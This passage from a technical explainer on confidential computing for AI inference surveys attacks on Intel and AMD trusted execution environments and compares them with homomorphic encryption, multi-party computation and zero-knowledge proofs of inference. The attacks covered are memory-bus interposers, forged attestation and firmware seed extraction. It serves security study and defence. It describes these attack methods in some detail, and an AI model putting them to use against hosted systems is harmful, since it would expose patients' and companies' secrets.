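OTRO also leaves the prompt's length visible. Lee and colleagues estimated how much this reveals to an observer who knows that a prompt is one of 20,000 real ones. Its length in bytes narrows the possibilities to the equivalent of about 46 equally likely prompts. The number of table lookups would narrow them further, to about three, so OTRO adds dummy lookups to hide the exact count. OTRO protects only the conversion of text to tokens and back, so it doesn't prevent leaks from a program that skips the weights of inactive neurons.

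### Reading and changing a VM's memory from the host

Other attacks give the host direct access to a VM's contents. Mior and Skyfall, both made public in November 2026, work against SEV-SNP. Mior targets the Reverse Map Table, in which AMD's processor records who owns each page of memory. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes how a team at ETH Zurich interfered with the AMD Secure Processor while it was filling in the table at start-up. This left part of the table uninitialised, including the entry that protects the table itself, so the hypervisor could change the ownership records.

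In one attack on AMD's protection, researchers switched on debugging for a VM that prohibited it, which let them read and write its memory. This worked in all 1,000 attempts. They also copied the measurement of a harmless VM into a malicious one, so that a genuine AMD chip signed an attestation report describing the wrong software. Ciphertext hiding, the feature that stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, did not prevent either result.

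Mior requires control of the hypervisor, the BIOS and a card such as a GPU. AMD's stated threat model for SEV-SNP still covers this attack, because AMD treats the BIOS as untrusted. The team tested one processor from Zen 5, the newest AMD server generation in these tests, and thinks the two previous generations may also be vulnerable.

Skyfall, from ETH Zurich and Google, requires only control of the hypervisor. If a VM fails to start, the processor can skip the usual clean-up and leave part of the VM's saved state in its caches, where the hypervisor can read it through a timing leak disclosed in 2025. The team recovered register contents and a disk-encryption key. To get the key, they modified the test VM to pause at the right moment, although they say an existing technique for running a VM step by step could replace this change.

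AMD released firmware against Mior and processor microcode against Skyfall, both dated August 12. It planned to deliver the accompanying platform firmware to server makers in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior. Mior became public before its delivery was due. Cloud customers have to wait for the operator to install all of these updates because they cannot do it themselves.

Mior is the latest in a series of attacks. Some of the same researchers had already corrupted the ownership table during start-up with RMPocalypse and Fabricked. *Staleus* (2026) describes another attack, which makes the Secure Processor and the main processor cores read different contents from the same memory and gives the hypervisor read and write access to a fully attested VM. AMD fixed Fabricked with updates in late 2025, but they do not address Mior, which is a separate flaw.

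Intel's trusted software has had flaws too. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) examined TDX 1.5, which can move a running VM between servers and run VMs inside one another. These features added 34,862 lines to the TDX module, all of them part of the trusted computing base. The reviewers found vulnerabilities and built working exploits for some of them.

When a chip maker fixes a flaw of this kind, it raises the firmware's version number, which the attestation report includes. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, the notice about Fabricked, lists the minimum version for each affected processor. A hospital can refuse to send its key to a server with older firmware, provided the reported number is true.

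### How a report can falsely show updated firmware

On AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, an attacker can forge that number using software alone. Shen and Qin (2026) did so in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* by extracting the secret from which the chip derives its signing keys.

AMD had designed these keys to stop old, flawed firmware from posing as new firmware. Each chip has its own root seed and computes a chain of values from it:

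s₂₅₅ = root seed, and sᵥ₋₁ = H(sᵥ)

H is a hash function, and firmware with version number v receives a signing key based on sᵥ. Version 10 can hash its own value to get the one for version 9, but it would have to reverse the hash to get the one for version 11, which is infeasible. An attacker who breaks version 10 can therefore sign reports for version 10 and older versions only. (The real chip repeats this chain for three layers of firmware, each with its own number.)

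Anyone with the root seed can compute every value in the chain. Shen and Qin first ran their own code on the Secure Processor by using old firmware with a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021. They then extracted the seed, which is stored in the chip's fuses, by exploiting the fuses' missing write protection. With the seed, they could sign a valid report for any firmware version, including one in which AMD has fixed every known flaw. Installing an update does not change the seed.

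AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* describes the first step as a legacy attack that does not work on firmware released since 2021. AMD told the researchers that the second step required no action because it depends on the first. But a dishonest operator can reinstall the old firmware. Customers were supposed to detect this by checking the version number in the attestation report, but an attacker who has the seed can make the report show whatever number they expect.

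Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, and each chip has a different seed, so an attacker must extract a seed from a machine they control. A customer who wants protection from the operator should still not trust the firmware version a Milan chip reports. Customers worried only about other tenants lose much less protection, because those tenants cannot rewrite the server's firmware.

### Devices on the memory bus

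Server memory encryption is deterministic and lacks freshness. Someone with physical access can exploit both weaknesses by placing an interposer between the processor and a memory module.

Two attacks from 2025 broke this protection on DDR4, an older type of memory. In WireTap, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue matched repeated ciphertexts to their contents. Intel acknowledges that this method can expose SGX attestation keys. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Battering RAM, a $50 device from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, gave attackers read and write access to SGX enclaves and let them plant backdoors in SEV-SNP VMs.

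TEE.fail extended WireTap's approach to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Earlier work had put the cost of equipment for such an attack at around $170,000. *Poster*, a summary of TEE.fail by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, reports that they built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. The device only observes memory traffic, and the attacker also needs control of the host software to coordinate the observations.

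The method resembles the earlier example, in which an observer learned to recognise the ciphertexts for "clear" and "tumour". When a program signs a message, it repeatedly picks from a small set of intermediate values, and each choice depends on part of its secret key. Chuang and colleagues matched the ciphertexts to the values and recovered the key from a single signing operation. They targeted the Intel-supplied enclave whose key underlies attestation for both SGX and TDX. Intel's attestation system gave the machine they attacked the status "UpToDate", so the attack did not rely on a missing update.

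With this key, they could sign a report for any SGX or TDX software on any computer, including one with no TEE. They used it against several real systems:

- BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain inside TDX. A malicious operator could extract its secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection.
- Dstack, a toolkit for running applications in TDX. The researchers ran a chat interface for a language model with no TEE protection while it passed NVIDIA's confidential computing check.
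- Secret Network, a blockchain for private contracts. They extracted a key directly from its enclave and used it to obtain the master key that all of the network's validators share.

The dstack result shows how breaking a CPU can also defeat a GPU's protection. Without breaking the GPU, the researchers presented a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer and used a forged TDX report to make it appear to come from their own. Only the VM's report covers the model and program, so the GPU's report provides little assurance when the VM's report is forged.

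Chuang and colleagues also extracted signing keys from a SEV-SNP VM on a server with a Zen 5 processor, AMD's newest generation. Ciphertext hiding was switched on, but it only stops the hypervisor from reading the ciphertext. The VM was running a standard cryptographic library written to take the same time whatever the key, which prevents many side-channel attacks but not this one.

Intel told the researchers that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with a microcode update. Programs can protect themselves by randomising what they write to memory, but The Hacker News (2025) reports that such countermeasures are likely to be expensive. It also found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside a laboratory.

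*DDRop*, disclosed in September 2026, changes the data the processor reads instead of observing memory traffic. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used $159 of parts to build an interposer that drops selected writes to memory. The processor then accepts the old data, as in the earlier replay example, where the program read "clear" for a patient with a tumour.

The device takes minutes to install. It runs at full DDR5 speed, whereas earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice. Once it is installed, the attacker works entirely through software and does not need a bug in the victim's VM.

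On TDX, the researchers suppressed the writes that prepare a new address-translation table, which left stale contents of their choosing in place. This gave a VM under their control access to any physical memory in the server. They used it in two ways:

- They switched a victim's VM into debug mode, copied its memory in plaintext and restored the original settings. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success, and the victim's attestation status did not change.
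- They overwrote the measurement of their own malicious VM with that of a trusted one. The TDX module then signed a valid report for the wrong software.

TDX's optional integrity mode, which adds the authentication codes described earlier, blocks the attack on another customer's VM but does not stop attackers from forging the measurement of their own VM. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the researchers consider DDRop the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, rather than only read data from it.

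### Whether physical attacks should count

Intel and AMD responded to the memory-bus attacks of 2025 by citing limits they had already published. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change the company's position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out mitigations for the same reason. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* takes the same position on another attack that requires access to the motherboard.

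The researchers object that many customers use TEEs for purposes that the makers' published limits exclude. Chuang and colleagues note that server TEEs rely on the operator for physical security, while many applications use them to avoid trusting the operator. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with a machine at home if it presents a valid attestation report, so the adversary in these networks is someone with physical access to the machine.

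De Meulemeester and colleagues make the same point about cloud computing, where providers advertise confidential VMs as protection from the providers themselves. They list three ways an attacker could reach a guarded server: a dishonest technician or contractor, a memory module altered during shipping, and a government that compels access. SecurityWeek reports that the Battering RAM team named similar routes.

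The Confidential Computing Consortium's definition is partly responsible for the confusion because it lists people with physical access among the excluded parties. Its more modest aim of making snooping uneconomic is also in doubt, since equipment costing $159 or even $1,000 in parts is no longer much of an economic barrier. Attackers still have to get near the server and need the skill to carry out the attack, though the DDRop team is publishing its board designs and firmware.

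A hospital that rents from a large cloud company can rely on locks, cameras and staff checks to limit what an insider can reach. Someone using a chat service that an AI company runs in its own data centre has less protection, because that company can open the server whenever it likes. The hardware still makes casual or accidental access by staff much harder, but the user relies on the company's conduct and its auditors to prevent it from deliberately reading prompts.

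### Stolen keys and recorded data

A well-guarded data centre does not fully protect its customers, because attackers can choose which chip to break. Suppose someone buys a TDX server and extracts its attestation key with a memory-bus device. An accomplice who has compromised the cloud company's network software then redirects the hospital's connection to an ordinary computer, which signs a report with the stolen key. The report contains the expected measurement and the hospital's fresh nonce, and its certificate chain leads to Intel's root key. The hospital's checks all succeed, so it sends the key to the patient records, although nobody has touched the cloud company's hardware.

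An attacker with one stolen key can vouch for any number of machines that never had protection, and this works against any verifier that accepts every genuine chip of the right type. A chip maker can revoke a key that it knows to be stolen, but it may never learn of the theft. Since TEE.fail, several blockchain projects have therefore started to accept only listed processors or machines in known cloud data centres.

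Someone who steals an attestation key can impersonate a TEE from then on, but cannot use the key to decrypt past conversations, because it is used only for signing. Recordings of the encrypted traffic stay unreadable if both sides generated new secrets for each session and then deleted them, as in the Diffie–Hellman exchange described earlier.

Other recordings can become readable later. Jo and colleagues point out that an attacker can decode the neuron patterns offline, at any time after the user's session. An operator could record the patterns from a model whose weights are secret and decode them years later if the weights leak. Stolen decryption keys are even more serious. The operator stores the hospital's encrypted records and the company's encrypted weights, and can keep copies indefinitely. If an attack on the VM later exposes the key to those files, every saved copy becomes readable.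 The hospital can change its key and re-encrypt the records, but this does not protect the copies the operator already has.

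## What cryptography guarantees instead, and what it costs

A TEE must decrypt the hospital's records to compute on them, and it does so inside a machine the operator controls. Most attacks on TEEs exploit this arrangement, which cryptographic methods avoid. With some of these methods, the operator never holds the decrypted data, while others let the user check a result without trusting the machine that produced it.

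### What a security proof says

Cryptographers usually prove a scheme secure by a reduction. Suppose a program could tell an encryption of "clear" from an encryption of "tumour" without the key. The proof shows how to use that program to solve a mathematical problem, such as recovering hidden numbers from a large set of slightly wrong equations. Mathematicians have worked on that problem for years without finding a feasible method. If there isn't one, the program can't exist.

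The proof holds no matter who owns the hardware, because it assumes the attacker already sees everything the server sees. Opening the case and tapping the memory bus would reveal nothing more. Cryptographers measure the difficulty of breaking a scheme in bits. A scheme has 128-bit security if the best known attack takes about 2¹²⁸ operations, which would take a computer doing 10¹⁸ operations a second about ten trillion years.

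A TEE's guarantee depends on a product instead. In *FlashProve-Next*, a proposal for proving the answers of commercial AI services, Song (2026) writes that a TEE's customer has to trust the chip vendor's root keys and firmware, and the chip's resistance to side channels. A flaw in any of these can void the guarantee. Song adds that this kind of attestation ties a service to specific GPUs and does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

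Security proofs also have limits. They assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, which nobody has proved for the problems used in practice. They cover the mathematical description of a scheme but not the program that implements it, which may have bugs. They also don't cover attackers outside their definition, such as a thief who copies the key from the hospital's own computer.

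### Homomorphic encryption: adding numbers the server cannot read

Suppose the hospital wants a server to add 4 and 7 without seeing them. In this toy scheme everyone keeps only the last three digits of any result, and the hospital's secret key is 123. To encrypt a number m, the hospital picks a random number a and a small random error e, and computes

b = 123a + 10m + e

It sends a and b to the server.

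| | a | e | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption of 4 | 57 | +2 | 7,011 + 40 + 2 = 7,053, kept as 053 |
| Encryption of 7 | 318 | −1 | 39,114 + 70 − 1 = 39,183, kept as 183 |
| Server's sum | 375 | | 236 |

The server adds each column and returns 375 and 236. The hospital computes 123 × 375 = 46,125, keeps 125 and subtracts it from 236. That leaves 111, which it rounds to 110 and divides by 10 to get 11.

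Without the errors, anyone who knew one number and its ciphertext could usually find the key with simple algebra. Adding errors and using a key made of many numbers turns finding the key into a problem called learning with errors, which nobody knows a feasible way to solve.

The errors also cause much of the extra computation. They grow with every addition and much faster with multiplication, and in the toy scheme an error above 5 would make the hospital round to the wrong answer. The server therefore must periodically refresh its ciphertexts with a slow procedure called bootstrapping. *ENSI* (2025) reports that bootstrapping took 62.3% of the running time in an earlier system for encrypted language models, and that its own design cut the share to 1% by merging the refresh with another step.

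Ciphertexts are also much larger than the data they encrypt. *Cachemir* (2026), a system for generating text under encryption, packs 32,768 numbers into a ciphertext made of two lists of 65,536 coefficients, each up to 1,763 bits long. The ciphertext can take up as much as 29 MB, compared with 64 KB for the same numbers unencrypted at two bytes each. The server can only add and multiply, so it has to use polynomials to approximate other steps in the model, such as the softmax function that weighs words against one another.

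Homomorphic encryption hides the prompt and the answer from the server, but it doesn't show that the server did the right computation. A server that added 5 to the result, or ran a cheaper model, would also return a valid ciphertext. Homomorphic encryption also usually leaves the weights in plaintext on the server, so a model company that rents the machine would need another way to protect them from the cloud provider.

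### Multi-party computation: averaging figures from random shares

Three hospitals, A, B and C, want the average of their monthly tumour counts, which are 12, 30 and 18. Each hospital splits its count into three random-looking shares that add up to the count, again keeping only the last three digits of the sum. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other two hospitals.

| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C |
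|---|---|---|---|
| A's count, 12 | 741 | 388 | 883 |
| B's count, 30 | 205 | 516 | 309 |
| C's count, 18 | 660 | 047 | 311 |
| Sum that the holder announces | 606 | 951 | 503 |

The announced sums add up to 2,060, and the hospitals keep only the last three digits, 060. Dividing 60 by three gives the correct average of 20. A received 205 from B, but B was equally likely to send 205 whatever its count was. This privacy doesn't depend on any hard problem, so even an attacker with unlimited computing power would learn nothing from the share.

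The privacy of secure multi-party computation depends on the parties running it. A language model service would typically split each prompt into shares held by two or three servers, each run by a different organisation. If enough of them pool their shares, they can read everything, and in many three-server protocols two are enough. The fastest protocols also assume that the parties are "semi-honest", meaning that they follow the instructions but may try to learn from what they receive. In these protocols, a party that breaks the rules can corrupt the result without anyone noticing. Stricter protocols detect this but are slower.

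Each server can add shares by itself, but multiplying two secret numbers generally requires the servers to exchange messages or prepare random data beforehand. A language model performs billions of multiplications per word. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) notes that this communication makes up a large part of the overhead. But multi-party computation can hide both inputs. *From Models to Services* (2026) explains that with two parties, the user learns nothing about the weights beyond what the results reveal, and the provider doesn't see the prompt.

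### Zero-knowledge proofs: checking an answer against committed weights

Zero-knowledge proofs address the worry that a provider has secretly substituted a cheaper model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a scheme in which a provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it.

Suppose a model has two weights, 3 and 5. It multiplies each of its two inputs by the corresponding weight and adds the results, so the inputs 2 and 4 give 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26. All arithmetic below keeps only the remainder after division by 101.

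1. The company publishes a hash of its weights together with some random data. This is its commitment. The hash ties the company to those weights, and the random data stops others from testing guesses.
2. A user sends 2 and 4, and the company claims that the output is 26.
3. The company picks a random mask, say (40, 17), and commits to it as well. It sends the output the mask would give as weights: 40 × 2 + 17 × 4 = 148, which leaves 47.
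4. The user replies with a random challenge, say 10.
5. The company returns the mask plus ten times the weights, (70, 67).
6. The user runs these as weights and gets 70 × 2 + 67 × 4 = 408, which leaves 4. The answer should equal the mask's output plus ten times the claimed output, 47 + 260 = 307, which also leaves 4.

If the company had falsely claimed 27, it would have passed the check for only one of the 101 possible challenges, because it fixed the mask and its output before it received the challenge. The user learns nothing about the weights from (70, 67), because the random mask makes every pair equally likely.

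The user must also know that (70, 67) came from the committed numbers. In one common method, the company uses an error-correcting code to encode the weights as a longer, redundant list, then hashes the entries in a tree. The company opens a few entries at random positions, and the user checks that they combine in the same way. Because the list is redundant, a false combination would differ from it in many places. In practice, a hash of the messages so far usually replaces the user's challenge, so anyone can check the finished proof later.

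Each opened entry reveals a little about the weights, so a commitment needs built-in randomness to mask what the openings reveal, and that randomness runs out. According to *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which presents a rival system, Anthropic's proof system FlashProve can use one commitment for at most 688,127 batches of requests. Sable has no such masking. Solberg calculates that it would leak a secret model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, and intends it for models whose weights are public.

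A proof of this kind shows that the computation was correct and can keep the weights secret, but it doesn't hide the prompt from the provider, which has to run the model on it.

A cryptographic proof also applies only to an exactly defined computation. Ordinary serving software doesn't perform one, because its floating-point results vary with the GPU program and with which requests the server processes together. Sable and FlashProve therefore prove the computation of an integer version of the model, which behaves slightly differently. Sable's integer version of the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B picked the same most likely next word-piece as the original at 86.3% of positions. For FlashProve, the two versions disagreed at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of text. The provider has to serve the integer version to its users, or the proof will cover a different model from the one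 they used.

Song's alternative leaves the serving software unchanged and proves that random samples of its computation are correct to within a rounding tolerance. This guarantee is looser. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every response and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth would make the proofs take about 6.6 times as much work.

### What the three methods cost for language models

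*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the fastest recent result for homomorphic encryption. The implementation ran all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, over an encrypted 128-token input on one H100. It was 4.51 times as fast as an earlier system that took 1,651.9 seconds, which implies a time of about 366 seconds. Without encryption, an H100 does the same work, roughly two trillion arithmetic operations, in well under a tenth of a second, so encryption makes it more than 3,000 times slower. *TurboFHE* (2026) automatically spreads such jobs over several GPUs, but still describes encrypted inference as demanding in computation and memory.

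Recent figures for multi-party computation at this scale are harder to find. The survey *From Models to Services* reports that most tests of cryptographic inference stop at models the size of BERT, which has a few hundred million parameters. In 2023, PUMA became the first system to run a model with seven billion, taking about five minutes per token. At that rate, a 100-token reply would have taken more than eight hours. Newer protocols use GPUs. *FuseFSS* (2026), for example, tests 128-token inputs on two servers, each with an RTX PRO 6000, and assumes that both servers are semi-honest. The survey, published in November 2026, still puts the delay orders of magnitude above that of unprotected inference.

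Proofs of correctness have improved much faster. *DiFR* (2025) cites a 2025 system that needed 2,646 seconds per token for a seven-billion-parameter model. FlashProve can prove outputs from a 400-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 4, which uses about 16 billion parameters for each token. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) reports that FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds to prove the next token after a 1,024-token prompt, and that verifying the proof takes about 21 seconds.

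| Method | Source | Model and task | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption | Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, one pass over 128 tokens | One H100 | About 366 s |
| Multi-party computation (2023) | *From Models to Services*, on PUMA | A 7B model, one generated token | Three parties | About 5 min |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Merbaum and colleagues, on FlashProve | Llama 4 (400B), proof of one token after a 1,024-token prompt | One H100 | 58.8 s |
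| Proof that doesn't hide the weights | Solberg | Qwen2.5-32B, proof of a 4,096-token sequence | One RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s |
| TEE | | Large models on confidential GPUs | H100 or newer | Usually well under twice the unprotected time |

The table's first two rows aren't directly comparable with the next two, because the first two give the time to compute an answer privately, while the next two give the time to prove an answer that the user may already have. FlashProve is faster with volume, handling about 111 tokens per second in batches of 24, or roughly nine seconds per 1,024-token window. But most of those tokens are the prompt, and by default each proof checks only the one token that follows. Song puts FlashProve's overhead at 71 to 93 times the normal time for processing a prompt, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*,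 gives a similar range of 70 to 95.

Solberg's proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the inference and costs about 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. It covers the whole reply, including the random choice of words and the decision to stop. FlashProve doesn't check the random choice, and it would accept a reply that the provider cut short. But it hides the weights, and its proofs are 18.8 MB, compared with 134.8 MiB for Solberg's.

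An overhead of this size is more practical for proofs than for private inference, because the provider can make proofs afterwards and only for some answers. If an auditor asks for proof of one answer in a thousand, an overhead of 80 times adds about 8% to the average computation per answer. The provider must record all its answers before it learns which ones the auditor will pick. Otherwise, it could run the right model only when it expects a check.

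Proofs that take less computation also check less of the inference. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to a record of the whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds and then opens a single path through the network. An older zero-knowledge system took 388.3 seconds to prove inference with a seven-billion-parameter model. The lightweight proof contains the activations and weights along the opened path, so it isn't zero-knowledge.

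When the weights are public, users can do much of the checking themselves. In Merbaum and colleagues' system, the server performs the large matrix multiplications, and the user's computer spot-checks them and does the remaining steps. With an ordinary laptop, the system produced 7 to 15 verified tokens per second from the same Llama 4 model, with almost no extra work for the server. In this mode, the server sees the prompt.

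Proofs of training are further from practical use. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) took 130.6 seconds to generate a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model and a 512-token challenge. Committing to the weights took another 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or about half an hour for that model. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, far more than the challenge contained.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) called TEEs the only pragmatic way to protect language model inference. Later figures support that view for keeping prompts private on a large model. FlashProve and Sable have made cryptography a realistic way to audit which model gave an answer, but using it for every request still takes a lot of computation.

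### How each guarantee fails

| Method | What breaks the guarantee | Possible repair | Effect on past data |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE | A flaw in the chip or firmware, a stolen signing key, or tampering with the hardware | Firmware updates for some flaws, new chips for others | Saved files become readable if the attacker obtains the key to them |
| Homomorphic encryption | A feasible solution to the underlying problem, parameters that are too small, or theft of the user's key | Larger parameters or another scheme, for new data only | Every saved ciphertext becomes readable |
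| Multi-party computation | Collusion between enough parties, or one attacker who breaks into enough of them | Different parties, for new data only | Exposed if the parties kept their shares |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A flaw in the proof system, its hash function or the checking program | A corrected system and new proofs | Old proofs lose their value as evidence; the weights are exposed only if the hiding also fails |

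Users are unlikely to notice any of these failures as they happen. TEE.fail showed that a broken TEE can still pass its checks. People who can solve the problem behind an encryption scheme can decrypt saved copies on their own computers, colluding servers only have to compare files, and a verifier cannot tell a forged proof from a genuine one. Cryptography has the advantage of openness, because researchers anywhere can study a published scheme without access to a factory, which improves the chance that someone honest finds a flaw first.

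An attack on a chip starts with one machine, although a stolen attestation key can extend it to many. By contrast, a mathematical breakthrough against an encryption scheme affects all its users at once, including those who stopped using it years ago, if someone kept their ciphertexts.

Software can have bugs even when the mathematics behind it is sound. Solberg reports that the FlashProve team proved its protocol secure in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The programs that carry out the protocol have only been tested.

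### When the mathematics itself fails

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", so the only remedy is to switch to other algorithms. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. They are withholding their methods and have not named the affected algorithms. They also say the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms chosen to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to these standards by mid-2027.

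TEE customers have no reason to feel safer than users of cryptography after this news, because attestation relies on public-key cryptography for its signatures and key exchange. An attacker who could forge the signatures could produce a valid report for any software without stealing a key or touching a chip. An attacker who could break the key exchange could read recorded sessions, including any decryption keys the hospital had sent to the TEE. Only the small group with access to the findings can know whether a particular TEE uses an affected algorithm. A buyer can ask the chip maker whether an update could move its attestation to post-quantum algorithms, or whether that would require new chips.

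Separate results that Anthropic published on November 30 bear more directly on homomorphic encryption. CKKS, the scheme that Fan and colleagues and *Cachemir* use, rests on Ring-LWE, a version of learning with errors whose equations have extra algebraic structure that makes them faster to process. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement from a group of cryptographers who review such incidents, describes a new quantum attack on some versions of that problem. The attack is far from practical, because even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the NIST standards that use similar structure, and older attacks need less computation. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on mainstream schemes of this family, and none on schemes without the extra structure.

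The new attack's advantage grows with the size of the structured blocks. The two NIST standards that CIRG examined use blocks of 256 coefficients, while *Cachemir* uses blocks of 65,536. CIRG's estimates of the computing resources the attack needs cover only the NIST standards, so it is unclear how much of homomorphic encryption's safety margin the attack removes.

CIRG expects others to improve the attack. It advises designers to choose the highest security level that is practical for them, to combine schemes with different mathematical foundations and to make each scheme easy to replace. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, likewise recommends parameters large enough to withstand further advances, and argues that confidence in a scheme should come from how well it has withstood rigorous attack. She co-founded a company that sells homomorphic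 encryption, but her advice runs against the company's short-term interest, since larger parameters would further slow a method that is already slow.

### Hybrids of TEEs and ordinary GPUs

Some designs run only part of a model in a TEE and leave the heavy computation to an ordinary GPU. The simplest kind, such as *SecureInfer* (2025), keeps the sensitive parts of the model in the TEE and runs the rest on the GPU. *SecureInfer* comes close to the speed of an unprotected GPU, but the operator can copy whatever runs outside the TEE.

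Slalom (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) hides the input instead. The TEE adds random noise to the input, the GPU multiplies the sum by the weights, and the TEE subtracts the effect of the noise. In the two-weight model from before, if the input is (2, 4) and the noise is (70, 31), the GPU receives only (72, 35). It returns 3 × 72 + 5 × 35 = 391, which leaves a remainder of 88 when divided by 101. The TEE already has the result for the noise alone, 62, and subtracts it to get 26. It can also check the GPU's work with a secret random test.

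The difficulty is that calculating the noise's result, 62, takes the same multiplication that the TEE was supposed to avoid. Slalom does this multiplication ahead of time, with fresh noise for every request, so the total work is no smaller. To avoid a new multiplication for each request, later designs stored a few noise vectors with their results and mixed them in new random proportions each time.

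*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) showed that this shortcut fails even if the TEE is perfect. Suppose the TEE has stored a single noise vector, (1, 3), and adds a random multiple of it to every input. If the input is (2, 4) and the multiple is 30, the GPU receives (32, 94). An attacker who computes three times the first number minus the second gets 96 − 94 = 2. The noise cancels for any multiple, so this is the same result the unmasked input would give, 3 × 2 − 4. With ten stored vectors and inputs thousands of numbers long, the noise still covers only a small part of the space, which the attacker can map by watching enough requests.

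The consequences depend on what the noise was protecting. One system that Saini and colleagues broke lets a company place its model on a customer's device with the weights in an order kept secret inside the TEE. They recovered the secrets of one layer of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model in about six minutes, and showed that the attack scales to models with 405 billion parameters. Two other systems detect tampering by mixing test inputs with known answers into the GPU's work. An attacker who can recognise the tests can answer them correctly and falsify the other results.

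Merbaum and colleagues keep precomputation but build the noise differently. They combine a few randomly chosen columns of a very large public table, so the TEE can remove the noise with little computation. The noise looks random to anyone who cannot solve a hard problem from coding theory, so the privacy of the input again depends on a mathematical assumption. They tested a trusted GPU that offloaded work to an untrusted one while running the 72-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-72B. The trusted GPU took 19 to 27 milliseconds per generated token, not counting the time to prepare the noise beforehand. The untrusted GPU has access to the weights, so the design suits public models.

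### What the output gives away

Multi-party computation hides everything "beyond what is revealed by the output itself" (*Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications*, 2025), but the output can reveal individual inputs. If three hospitals learn that they had 60 cases in total, A and C can combine their own counts of 12 and 18 to work out that B had 60 − 12 − 18 = 30. If a fourth hospital joins and the average rises from 20 to 24, everyone can calculate that the new hospital had 4 × 24 − 60 = 36.

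The same holds for homomorphic encryption, zero-knowledge proofs and TEEs, all of which deliver the correct output to its intended recipient. A trained model is one such output, and *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems* (South, 2025) reviews studies in which users reconstructed entire training examples from models that had memorised them. Limiting that leak requires changing the output itself, as differential privacy does.

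## Deciding whether a job justifies a trusted execution environment

Neither a TEE nor cryptography limits what the output reveals, so whether to use one of them depends on who could read the inputs while the computation runs. Answering six questions in order is enough to decide most cases.

1. Must secrets of different owners meet in one computation? If so, whoever runs an ordinary server for the job could read all of them. Go to question 3.
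2. If the secrets have a single owner, does that owner distrust whoever runs the machine? If not, stop here, because there is nobody for a TEE to keep out.
3. Can the distrusted party touch the hardware or put pressure on the chip maker? If so, a TEE cannot be the only safeguard, since cheap devices on the memory bus have defeated current ones.
4. How long must the secret stay secret? The owner of a long-lived secret should not leave encrypted copies with the operator, because the key may leak years later.
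5. Is the workload small enough for cryptography? Sums, averages and simple statistics usually are. Large language models are not, if the aim is to hide the prompts.
6. Would a contract do, or hardware of one's own? A contract deters a party that would probably get caught and has a lot to lose. Buying hardware removes the outside operator but takes money and staff.

Questions 1 and 2 describe different uses of the same technology. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that customers more often use confidential computing to hide work from a cloud provider than to combine several owners' secrets. Combining secrets takes more preparation because every owner has to review the program that keeps the secrets separate.

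For question 3, it helps to ask how far the other party would go. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three levels of adversary. A minimally adversarial party spends little on attacks and is very anxious not to get caught. A covertly adversarial party spends heavily but still wants to avoid detection. An openly adversarial party spends heavily and does not care who finds out.

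### Three hospitals training one model

Suppose three hospitals want to train a model on all their scans, but none may show its records to the others. If hospital A runs the machine, B and C must trust A's staff not to open the case. A large cloud company is a better choice because it has little use for the scans, guards its buildings and would lose customers if anyone caught it spying. None of the parties is likely to have influence over the chip maker.

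Patient records stay sensitive for a lifetime, and nobody can guarantee that a chip will stay secure that long. The hospitals should store the records themselves and send them over a new encrypted session for each training run, so that the cloud company has no encrypted files to keep. Training an image model takes too much computation to do with cryptography. A contract would let the hospitals sue after a leak, but it could not make the records secret again.

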